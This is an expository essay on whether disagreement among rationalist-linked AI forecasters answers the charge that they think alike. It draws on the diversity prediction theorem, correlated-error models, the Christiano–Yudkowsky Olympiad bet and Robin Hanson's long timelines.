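# Does disagreement among rationalist-linked AI forecasters answer the charge that they think alike?

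## The charge that AI forecasters think alike, and the reply

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach stated levels of ability and how fast the world will change afterwards. Many of the best-known forecasters have ties to two overlapping communities. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a blog and forum where people discuss how to reason well and, for much of the site's history, the dangers of advanced AI. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many have chosen to focus on AI risk. A forecaster counts as rationalist-linked here if work, funding, publication or long participation ties that person to either community, which is a matter of degree.

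The homogeneity critique is that people who read the same forums and take grants from the same funders come to share a worldview, so their forecasts are not independent evidence and their agreement should count for little. The reply is that rationalist-linked forecasters differ by decades on when the decisive kind of AI will arrive, and have argued for years over how sudden the change would be.

### Timelines, medians and takeoff

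A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. People tend to summarise it by its median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) on average a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Their median of 2033 is a weaker claim than a prediction that AGI will arrive that year, because it leaves a 50% chance that AGI arrives later or never.

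A gap between two forecasters' median dates shows a disagreement about AI only if both have roughly the same milestone in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other forecasters prefer "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The choice of milestone can change a forecast greatly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the report cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later.

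Takeoff is the course and speed of change once AI can do most of the work of improving AI or of running the economy. Forecasters mean different things by a "slow" takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Sarma and colleagues summarise him, measured takeoff by the time between human-level and superintelligent AI, and called it slow only if it took decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. At 3% annual growth, a doubling takes more than twenty years. People who defend slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore still expect unprecedented economic growth, as do their opponents.

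### The forecasters and their ties

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and longtime LessWrong writer. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then rapidly become more capable. It has close ties to the rationalist community. Scott Alexander, one of the community's most widely read bloggers, says on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast that he volunteered part-time for the team, helping with writing and publicity.

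Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI models, chips and spending and uses it to build forecasting models. Its rationalist ties are mostly through funding and staff. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, has been a major funder. Open Philanthropy also employed Ajeya Cotra when she wrote her 2020 "biological anchors" report, the most influential compute-centric model. Compute-centric models forecast AI milestones from how much computation those milestones require and when it will be available.

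Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has the oldest and perhaps the loosest connection to the rationalist community. He started the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many of the essays from which LessWrong grew. In 2008 they debated whether a single AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought it could not, and he has remained a critic of the community's views on AI.

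These people disagree in public, but they also work together. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is a joint piece by Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project co-founded AI Digest. The piece analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast a year of AI progress and Cotra came third.

### What the critics have written

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Some researchers average many such estimates, hoping to get a more reliable one. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why this should help, because "most forecasters might share the same biases".

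Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is selection. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. In the AI safety subcommunity, which they call "a bit insular", quoting a high probability of doom has become a signal of commitment. Hobbyist and professional forecasters overlap heavily with effective altruism, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to take up forecasting it. Evidence would normally weaken the influence of these initial views, but there is hardly any evidence on extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people largely keep the views they came in with. They add that none of this makes any individual forecaster biased, because the skew comes from who joins the group.

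They also say that their points about bias apply only to existential risk, which limits how far the essay can be used against AGI timelines. A few elections would expose a community of election forecasters who leaned towards incumbents, they note, but no track record can show that a forecaster exaggerates very rare events. Timelines fall between the two cases. The selection argument still applies, since a person who expects AGI within ten years has more reason to spend a career on the question than one who expects it in 2100. The argument that nobody could detect the bias applies less well, because forecasters can be scored on next year's benchmarks and revenues, even though the date of AGI can be scored only once.

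Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make a sociological version of the charge in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They contend that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. AI forecasting is one of the four core sites where they study this community, along with web forums and career advice, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) restates their findings as a risk of "epistemic monoculture" and adds a worry about the outsized influence of a small group on policy. It proposes requiring the group to document its claims and publish its materials, so that outsiders can challenge them even if the group stays close-knit.

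Sarma and colleagues make a milder complaint that doesn't mention communities. They say forecasting draws on a "narrow set of methods and disciplinary perspectives", and they would bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to challenge the assumptions that current forecasters share. Elsewhere in the report, they argue that the move towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and compute-centric models all show it independently. The homogeneity critique applies to exactly this kind of inference. If the people who answer the surveys and trade on the markets have read the models, agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

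The bluntest statements of the charge come from effective altruism's own online forum. A critic there complained in 2025 that the people predicting AGI soon are insular, intolerant of disagreement, and more like a niche subculture than a scientific community. The critic also said that they reinforce one another as their estimates of the time left until AGI keep shrinking.

Members who do not share that hostility have a similar worry about what they call deference, which means adopting someone else's timeline without checking the reasoning. The LessWrong post *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* describes blind deference as the mechanism behind groupthink. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* reports quoting probabilities close to their own unadjusted view to avoid feeding "deference cascades", but concedes that an unadjusted view is hard to separate from a deferential one, because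 their own came out of conversations with other people.

### Three ways of being alike

These texts do not all make the same accusation. The forum critic focuses on conclusions, saying that everyone in the group expects AGI soon. Ahmed and colleagues, and in their way Sarma and colleagues, focus on the framework, meaning the premises and type of model a forecaster uses, not the numbers that go into the model. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on errors.

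Forecasters can easily share a framework and disagree about the conclusion. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers example sentences for describing where one's timelines come from. In one of them, the speaker has put their own numbers into the biological anchors model after half an hour's thought, got a median of 2030, and is not sure whether to accept all of the model's assumptions. Cotra's own median in the 2020 report was around 2050. Although these forecasts are twenty years apart, both are wrong if the model is wrong about what a given amount of computation can achieve.

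Errors can be common to people who disagree about a great deal else. The survey that Epoch AI analysed has a good example. Its respondents included people who expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 and people who expected this later. The median respondent forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025. The true figure was $30.4 billion, so at least half of the respondents erred on the same side, and by a lot. Part of the cause may have been an input they all received, because the survey form quoted a baseline of $4.7 billion that relied on an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI reckons that a correct baseline of about $6.4 billion, combined with the fastest growth rate respondents commonly assumed, would still have given only $19.2 billion. (The error ran towards caution about AI. Critics generally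 expect this group's mistakes to run the other way.)

The critical post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* points out that the dates in *AI 2027* moved later while the Metaculus forecast went from 2030 to 2033 within a year. Forecasts that move together are weaker evidence of shared error than they may seem, because forecasters who follow the same news ought to revise in the same direction whether or not they share a bias.

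### The reply in premises

Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. This is close to the reply, but they present it as a finding about expert disagreement, not as an answer to the charge that AI forecasters think alike. The argument below is a reconstruction from the published disagreements.

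1. If membership of the community fixed what people believe about AI, rationalist-linked forecasters would give similar timelines and similar accounts of takeoff.
2. They do not. Their medians for comparable milestones lie decades apart, and they disagree sharply about how fast takeoff would be.
3. So membership does not fix what they believe about AI.
4. Forecasters whose beliefs the community does not fix reach their forecasts independently and have no large error in common.
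5. So where they do agree, their agreement is real evidence, and the homogeneity critique fails.

Steps 1 to 3 form a valid argument, and if the second premise is true, they refute the claim that everyone in the community reaches the same conclusion. That premise is true of the prominent forecasters but much less obviously true of the people who follow them. In the AI Digest survey, half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they are not a random sample, but Epoch AI describes their general outlook as fairly common within the AI safety community.

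The argument goes wrong at step 4, because a community can influence its members' beliefs without fully determining them. Suppose membership shifts everyone's median twenty years earlier, and the evidence doesn't justify the shift. The forecasts would be as far apart as before, but they would all include the same twenty-year error.

Disagreement answers the charge of a shared framework only if it comes from different premises or different kinds of model, and there is some evidence that it does. Lifland expects AGI early in the 2030s, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. Epoch AI traces a crucial part of the difference to whether rising benchmark scores are a good measure of progress towards human-level AI, which is a dispute about what counts as evidence. Even opponents have trouble finding a common doctrine. Barnett, Erdil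 and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that no single text or standard argument unifies the AI safety community, and settle on Yudkowsky as its central figure. Commenters replied that he does not represent it either. The paper is about extinction, however, and people who argue differently about extinction may still forecast AGI by the same method.

Answering the charge of shared error requires an even stronger premise, that whatever these forecasters still agree on is either true or unimportant to the date. The width of their disagreement can't establish that. Suppose three forecasters give medians of 2030, 2040 and 2060, and the milestone arrives in 2090. Their medians span thirty years, yet all of them are at least thirty years too early. Wide disagreement would not trouble Narayanan and Kapoor anyway, since they complain in the same essay that extinction estimates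 vary by orders of magnitude and that the people making them may share biases, and both complaints can be correct.

The leading forecasters cannot all be deferring to the same person, because their forecasts would then agree. But disagreement among their readers does not rule out deference. A hundred people who take their timelines from Cotra, Kokotajlo or Erdil will produce a wide spread of medians without adding anything to those three opinions.

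## What a wide spread of forecasts says about shared error

Take three forecasts of how long an AI milestone will take to arrive: 4, 13 and 40 years, the medians that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023. Their average is 19 years. An exact equation connects the distance between such forecasts to the accuracy of their average. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

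squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the forecasts

The variance measures how spread out the forecasts are. It is their average squared distance from their mean, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the true date.

The proof starts by writing each forecaster's error as the difference between the forecast and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over the forecasters, the cross term drops out because differences from an average always add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the variance of the forecasts plus the squared error of the average, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem. As *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out, this makes the theorem a mathematical fact, so it holds whether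 the forecasts come from experts, amateurs or dice.

The three forecasts lie 15 years below, 6 years below and 21 years above their mean of 19 years. The squares of these distances are 225, 36 and 441, so the spread, measured as their average, is 234. If the milestone arrives after 19 years, the average squared error of the individual forecasts is also 234, and subtracting the spread leaves a squared error of 0 for the average forecast. If the milestone takes 60 years, the individual forecasts are too early by 56, 47 and 20 years. Their average squared error is 1,915, and subtracting 234 leaves 1,681, the square of 41. The spread is therefore the same whether the average forecast is exactly right or 41 years too early.

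The theorem does guarantee that, in squared error, the average does at least as well as a forecaster picked at random. The gain can be small, though. In the 60-year case, averaging removes 234 of the 1,915 in squared error. Measured in plain years, it gains nothing, because the three forecasters miss by 41 years on average and so does their average forecast. In plain years, averaging helps only when the forecasts fall on both sides of the truth. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* explains that the average is sure to beat a random pick under any strictly convex measure of error, which roughly means one where a single miss of 40 years counts for more than two misses of 20.

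Although the theorem subtracts diversity from error, a more diverse group isn't necessarily more accurate, because diversity also raises the minimum error of the individual forecasts. The squared error of the average can't be negative, so the average squared error of the individuals must be at least the variance. Three forecasts with a variance of 234 therefore have a typical error of at least 15 years (the square root of 234), whenever the milestone comes. A wide spread proves that some of the forecasters are badly wrong, but it doesn't show whether their average is accurate. If every individual forecast is accurate, the average must be too, but no amount of diversity guarantees an accurate average. Romaniega (2023) discusses this "asymmetric role" of ability and diversity in a critique of a better-known theorem by Lu Hong and Page.

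In the LessWrong post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, Yudkowsky objects to a different use of the equation. He says it has always annoyed him when people take it to show that one should move towards the majority's opinion.

### Shared and individual error

The theorem describes one set of forecasts and one outcome. The homogeneity critique is about a tendency to err together, which calls for a model of where errors come from. The simplest one splits each forecaster's error in two:

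error of a forecaster = shared part + individual part

Each forecast's error has a shared part, which is the same for everyone, and an individual part. The shared part could come from a premise all the forecasters accept, a dataset they all use, or an event nobody could have foreseen. The individual parts are independent of one another and of the shared part. Because the shared part moves all the forecasts by the same amount, their spread depends only on the individual parts.

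Let S be the standard deviation of the shared part (the square root of its variance, and roughly the size of a typical error) and U the standard deviation of each individual part. Each forecaster's error then has variance S² + U². Any two forecasters have only the shared part in common, so the covariance of their errors is S², and the correlation between them is

r = S² / (S² + U²)

Averaging n forecasts partly cancels the individual parts of their errors but leaves the shared part, so the error of the average has variance S² + U²/n. In Page's more general version, the expected squared error of the average is the squared bias, plus the average variance divided by n, plus (n − 1)/n times the average covariance. As the group grows, the variance term shrinks towards zero, while the squared bias and the covariance remain.

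One can also ask how many fully independent forecasters, each as accurate as these, would give an equally good average. With m independent forecasters, the error of the average has variance (S² + U²)/m. Setting this equal to S² + U²/n and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Clemen and Winkler worked out the general theory in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), showing that a set of dependent sources is worth fewer independent ones, often surprisingly few. The practical question is the title of a follow-up article, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991). If forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, a group of any size is worth at most 1/r independent forecasters, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand forecasters are worth no more than two independent ones.

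Suppose the errors of ten forecasters have a shared part with a standard deviation of 10 years. If their individual parts have a standard deviation of only 5 years, their forecasts lie close together. The correlation between their errors is 100/125 = 0.8, and the ten are equivalent to 10/8.2 = 1.2 independent forecasters. If the individual standard deviation is 20 years instead, the forecasts scatter widely. The correlation falls to 100/500 = 0.2, and the effective number of forecasters rises to 10/2.8 = 3.6. By effective number, which seems to be the measure that matters to the homogeneity critique, the scattered group is three times as good. But its average is less accurate, with an error variance of 100 + 400/10 = 140, compared with 100 + 25/10 = 102.5 for the close group.

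These results are consistent because the effective number counts in units of one forecaster from the group, and a forecaster from the scattered group is much less informative. A third group, the misled group, shows when a wide spread would be good news. Its members are individually as accurate as those of the scattered group, with an error variance of 500, but they share most of that error.

| Group of ten | Shared standard deviation | Individual standard deviation | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Error variance of the average |
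| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close | 10 years | 5 years | 0.8 | 1.2 | 102.5 |
| Scattered | 10 years | 20 years | 0.2 | 3.6 | 140 |
| Misled | 20 years | 10 years | 0.8 | 1.2 | 410 |

The scattered group is much better than the misled group and somewhat worse than the close group, although it has a wider spread than either. People who cite a wide spread in defence of rationalist-linked forecasters are in effect comparing the scattered group with the misled one. They assume that individual accuracy is fixed, so any error that isn't shared must be individual. Their defence would work if we knew that was true. But when forecasts are unresolved, we can see only their spread, and we can't tell whether individual errors replace shared error or add to it.

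The reply is partly right in this model. Large individual errors make forecasters less redundant and make averaging worthwhile. In the scattered group, averaging cuts the error variance from 500 to 140. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no reason why averaging should help when forecasters share biases, but that is too strong if taken as a general rule, because averaging reduces whatever error isn't shared. It can't bring the variance in this example below 100, though, because that part comes from shared error, which is what the critics are complaining about.

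The model also shows that the effective number can mislead when forecasters talk to one another. If the scattered group met, averaged their forecasts and all adopted the result, their errors would be identical and the effective number would drop from 3.6 to 1. But the group's average would not change, and its error variance would still be 140.

Disagreement can reduce shared error, but only if forecasters disagree about the cause of the error. Suppose a premise makes ten forecasts 20 years too early, and five of the forecasters come to reject it. The forecasts split into two clusters 20 years apart, and their average is now 10 years too early. Suppose instead that all ten forecasters keep the premise, but five move their forecasts 10 years earlier because they become more optimistic about hardware, and the other five move theirs 10 years later because they become less optimistic. The clusters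 are again 20 years apart, but the average is still 20 years too early. Because the spread is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires knowing what the forecasters disagree about.

A dispute between forecasters should therefore be judged by which premises they contest and which they share. An error in a contested premise affects only some of the forecasts, so only part of it reaches the average, while an error in a shared premise reaches the average in full, however far apart the forecasters' dates are. Hanson makes a similar point about groups in general when he discusses Page's work in *When Differences Make A Difference*. If the people who are best at a kind of problem all tend to have similar tools, he writes, it can be wise to add some less able people who have different ones. By this standard, a forecaster who rejects a model's basic assumption may add more than several who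 put new numbers into the model.

### Measuring shared error on resolved questions

A list of the premises that forecasters share shows where they could share an error. Finding out whether they do requires comparing forecasts with outcomes over many questions that the same forecasters answered. If their forecasts tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions, their errors are correlated.

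Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, did this with three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro asked each model for a probability on the same 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, which had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro puts the effective number of forecasters at about 1.3, and the formula above gives 1.2, so asking three models was barely better than asking one.

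Spiro does not know for certain why the models err together, but first suggests that they all learned from large parts of the same public internet. If so, their errors could become correlated without the models copying one another. The same could happen to forecasters who work at separate organisations but read the same things.

The models made their forecasts in 2025, so their training data may have included some of the answers. To address this, Spiro dropped the 154 questions on which all three models were both correct and extremely confident, and the mean correlation barely changed (0.78). A more serious problem is that the measure subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast, which makes errors correlate even between forecasters who have nothing in common. Two people who picked probabilities uniformly at random, on questions half of which resolved yes, would have an error correlation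 of 0.75. The figure of 0.77 is therefore much weaker evidence that the models think alike than it first appears. Spiro contrasts it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from an earlier study instead of computing it for people answering these questions, so the two may not be comparable.

The "shared part" in the model above combines common bias with plain surprise. When something happens that nobody could have predicted, everyone who forecast it is wrong in the same direction, whatever they have been reading. Averaging the forecasts removes neither kind of error, but only a common bias supports the homogeneity critique. Over many separate questions, surprises tend to cancel out while a bias remains, so the direction of the language models' errors is the more informative result in Spiro's study. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, GPT-4o by 12 percentage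 points on average, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. An average of the three would still be 11 points too high.

A bias that holds in one period may not hold in the next. On technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the combined forecast of Metaculus users was 25 points too high on average. On those that resolved afterwards, it was 8 points too low. The first group had only 16 questions and the second had 8, so the reversal may be noise, but it is a reason not to correct today's AI forecasts for a bias found in old ones.

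The nearest equivalent for human forecasters of AI is a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the fields the questions covered, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had resolved. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation, so a good part of the participants' error was individual and cancelled out. But on AI, both groups erred in the same direction. On four questions about AI performance on mathematics and other tests, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems later achieved, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%.

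Four questions are a small sample, and because their outcomes are correlated, they provide only about as much evidence as one or two independent questions. If language models in general improve faster than people expect, they will beat expectations on most tests at once. To establish a shared bias about AI, one would want resolved questions that do not all depend on the same surprise, such as questions about revenue, chip production, hiring and how long research projects take.

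### The bet on an Olympiad gold medal

One of the four tournament questions was also the subject of a public bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have long disagreed about takeoff. In November 2021, they argued about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Christiano set out their predictions in the February 2022 LessWrong post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a less than 8% chance, and Yudkowsky a more than 16% chance, that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it under the contest's time limits. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

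They staked no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", because he had thought the event twice as likely as Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because 92% is not much more than 84%. Christiano at first suggested that if an AI won, anyone who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. When commenters objected that this was far too strong, he agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question.

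He said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yet he thought the bet had little to do with the deeper disagreement about whether AI progress is continuous. He and Yudkowsky had looked for questions that did, and for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but had not found a clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". This makes it harder to use their dispute as evidence of independence. They had very different pictures of takeoff but expected much the same things to happen in the next few years, and only those near-term expectations could be scored in time.

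In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal results on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each company's system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the IMO certified Google's result and that OpenAI had not officially entered. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs. This was enough for the bet, because Christiano had already said on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. A commenter on the original post reports that the market resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming.

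So Yudkowsky won, though less clearly than the medal suggests. Christiano's doubts were largely about the hardest problem, which neither system solved, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) also notes that the contest had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. The five problems that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved. With a more typical set, the same systems might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have gained his eighth of a bit.

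The gold medal is only weak evidence that Christiano and Yudkowsky share a bias towards underestimating AI. Both thought gold unlikely, but a well-calibrated forecaster who gives events a 16% chance will see about one in six of them happen. Suppose a critic believes that the two men underrate AI so badly that the events they consider this unlikely happen half the time. The gold medal was about three times as probable on the critic's view as on Yudkowsky's (50% against 16%), and about six times as probable as on Christiano's. Having two forecasts doesn't double the evidence, because both were about the same event. If ten unrelated questions had resolved, each with a forecast of 16%, and five had come out yes, the evidence would favour the critic by about 22 to 1. With twenty questions and ten of them yes, it would be about 500 to 1.

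The question was also not a random sample of their beliefs, since Christiano says on the market page that Yudkowsky picked the thing he most disagreed with. Christiano also says he had at first overestimated how hard the problems were. He raised his probability within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, without any news about AI, so he considers his initial mistake "not really about AI forecasting". He adds that this mistake was not the main reason for the surprise, because public progress in AI mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected.

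Even a proven bias would count against the rationalist community in particular only if other forecasters lacked it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave the gold medal an 8.6% chance, almost the same as Christiano did. The superforecasters, who qualified by forecasting well on questions of all kinds, gave it 2.3%.

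## Robin Hanson's long timelines and his case against sudden takeoff

Robin Hanson is the usual example of a rationalist-linked forecaster who expects human-level AI very late. In the early 2020s his median estimate was about 2150. He also rejects the idea of sudden takeoff that first made many people around LessWrong worry about AI.

Hanson's scepticism began with his own mistaken belief that machines must be close to outthinking people. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls forming it in 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, after reading about dramatic AI demonstrations. He left for Silicon Valley and spent nine years in AI research. He now says similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950.

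### The 2008 argument about foom

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about a scenario now called "foom". In it, an AI becomes able to improve itself, each improvement helps it make the next, and a single project overtakes the rest of the world before anyone can react.

Hanson looked back on the argument in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, which researches AI timelines. As he retold it, foom would start in one place, move very fast and be impossible to influence once under way. Since nobody could predict when or where it would start, anyone who wanted to affect the outcome would have to begin work early. Hanson accepted that this followed from the scenario and gave the scenario some probability, but he thought Yudkowsky gave it too much.

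Hanson saw little reason to hurry work on AI risk unless takeoff would be sudden, because people will later know more about AI and have more resources. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction.

Hanson (2023) restated his case in *AI risk, again*, after the release of ChatGPT. He agreed that the human species, farming and industry probably each took off because of a single innovation. But he wrote that these were the three biggest innovations in history, and that each time large parts of the existing world grew together, rather than one tiny part suddenly exterminating everything else. Extrapolating from those transitions, he expected the next one to last roughly a decade, long enough for ordinary testing of computer systems to reveal dangerous behaviour.

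LessWrong readers attacked both halves of this argument. One replied that small groups did take over, since humans began as a few thousand individuals in part of East Africa, farming began with at most a million people in Mesopotamia, and industry began with a few million in Britain. Another said that three past transitions are far too few to predict the length of a fourth with any precision. Both objections seem right, but they give little support to foom. The early farmers and industrialists were a small part of the world, as Yudkowsky's AI project would be, yet they took generations to transform it.

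### Many small steps

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few large advances account for much of it. He thinks progress in AI is not very lumpy, and his evidence comes mostly from innovation in general. He told AI Impacts that in every academic field, most papers get few citations and the most-cited ones get only a small share of the total. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on. A big idea also usually needs many small ones before it works, which smooths progress further. Hanson admitted that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, looked like a lump, but he thought it no more unusual than earlier lumps in seventy years of computing.

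The citation evidence is weak because it can't show whether AI is unusual. Hanson says that citations are about equally lumpy in every field, even if the fields differ in some more fundamental way.

Lumpiness matters because it determines how likely an early surprise is. Hanson supposes, as an example, that human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it will come in one leap that could happen at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, which he agrees would be high enough to justify doing something now. If it needs a long series of small advances, good and bad luck will mostly cancel out, and the wait will be within perhaps 10% of two centuries.

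A simple model covers the cases between these extremes. Suppose human-level AI requires k successive advances, each taking a random time that averages 200/k years. The total wait then averages 200 years, with a standard deviation of 200/√k years.

| Advances needed | Standard deviation of the wait | Chance of arrival within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 years | 14% |
| 4 | 100 years | 0.3% |
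| 100 | 20 years | practically zero |

Hanson's argument therefore works even if progress isn't very smooth, because four equal steps are enough to make an early arrival very unlikely.

But the model assumes the average of 200 years. Someone who sees a 10% chance that the true average is 20 years should give human-level AI about a 10% chance of arriving within 30 years, however small the steps are. Small steps can also come quickly. Christiano, like Hanson, expects fairly continuous progress, but in 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. To justify a date as late as 2150, Hanson needs a separate argument that much progress remains to be made.

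### What fraction of the way in twenty years?

That argument comes from a question he began putting to AI researchers in 2012. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, tells how the talks at a 2012 conference on probability in AI led him to look back over two decades of progress. He guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance from its abilities of twenty years earlier to human level, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If progress continues at the same rate,

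years needed in all = 20 / fraction covered in 20 years

A field that covered 5% of the distance in 20 years needs 20/0.05 = 400 years in all, so in 2012 it had 380 left. One that covered 10% needs 200 years and had 180 left. Hanson concluded more loosely that there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries.

He kept asking researchers until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later updated) tabulates their answers. The selection below adds the number of years each answer implies.

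| Researcher and year | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years needed in all | Pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 400 | Steady |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 200 | Steady |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 100 | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 2,000 | Accelerating |
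| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 200 | Slowing |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 200 | Accelerating |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations humans can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 4,000 | Not given |

Boi Faltings also said that constraint satisfaction programs, which find values that meet a set of conditions, had passed human level twenty years before, while Kautz said they were at human level then and had since passed it. The answers range from zero years to over 4,000, so the result depends heavily on which subfields human-level AI needs. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries, and that a broadly capable AI would take longer still because it would need most of them. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* treats human-level AI as arriving when the median subfield reaches human level,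 with the caveat that a few subfields might be enough or that some of the necessary ones may not exist yet.

Hanson sensibly asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a field around whatever succeeded.

Hanson's estimates conflict with the dates AI researchers give when asked directly. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, points out that researchers typically expect human-level AI in thirty or forty years, yet report that their own subfields have come only 5–10% of the way in twenty. Hanson trusts the progress estimates, arguing that people who think abstractly neglect messy details and become overconfident. He adds that researchers give dates about twice as far off when asked when most people will lose their jobs. These inconsistencies show that some of the answers must be wrong, but not which ones.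 Grace suggests that Hanson's small sample may have come from slow subfields, or from researchers who are hard to impress.

A larger survey supports her suspicion. In 2016, AI researchers answered a similar question about their subfields, and extrapolating from their answers gives human-level AI in 36 years, counted from 2020. The same extrapolation gives 142 years for those who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield, and 372 years for Hanson's group. Since Hanson argues that experienced researchers are the best judges of how far off human-level AI is, 142 years seems the fairest figure to judge his forecast by. That would be 2162, close to his own median.

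The extrapolation also assumes a constant pace, and the later answers cast doubt on that. In the full table, nine answers mention the pace. Researchers reported acceleration in four of them, three of which date from 2015 or 2016. Kautz and another researcher said it had happened in the previous five years, and a third researcher said the previous two or three.

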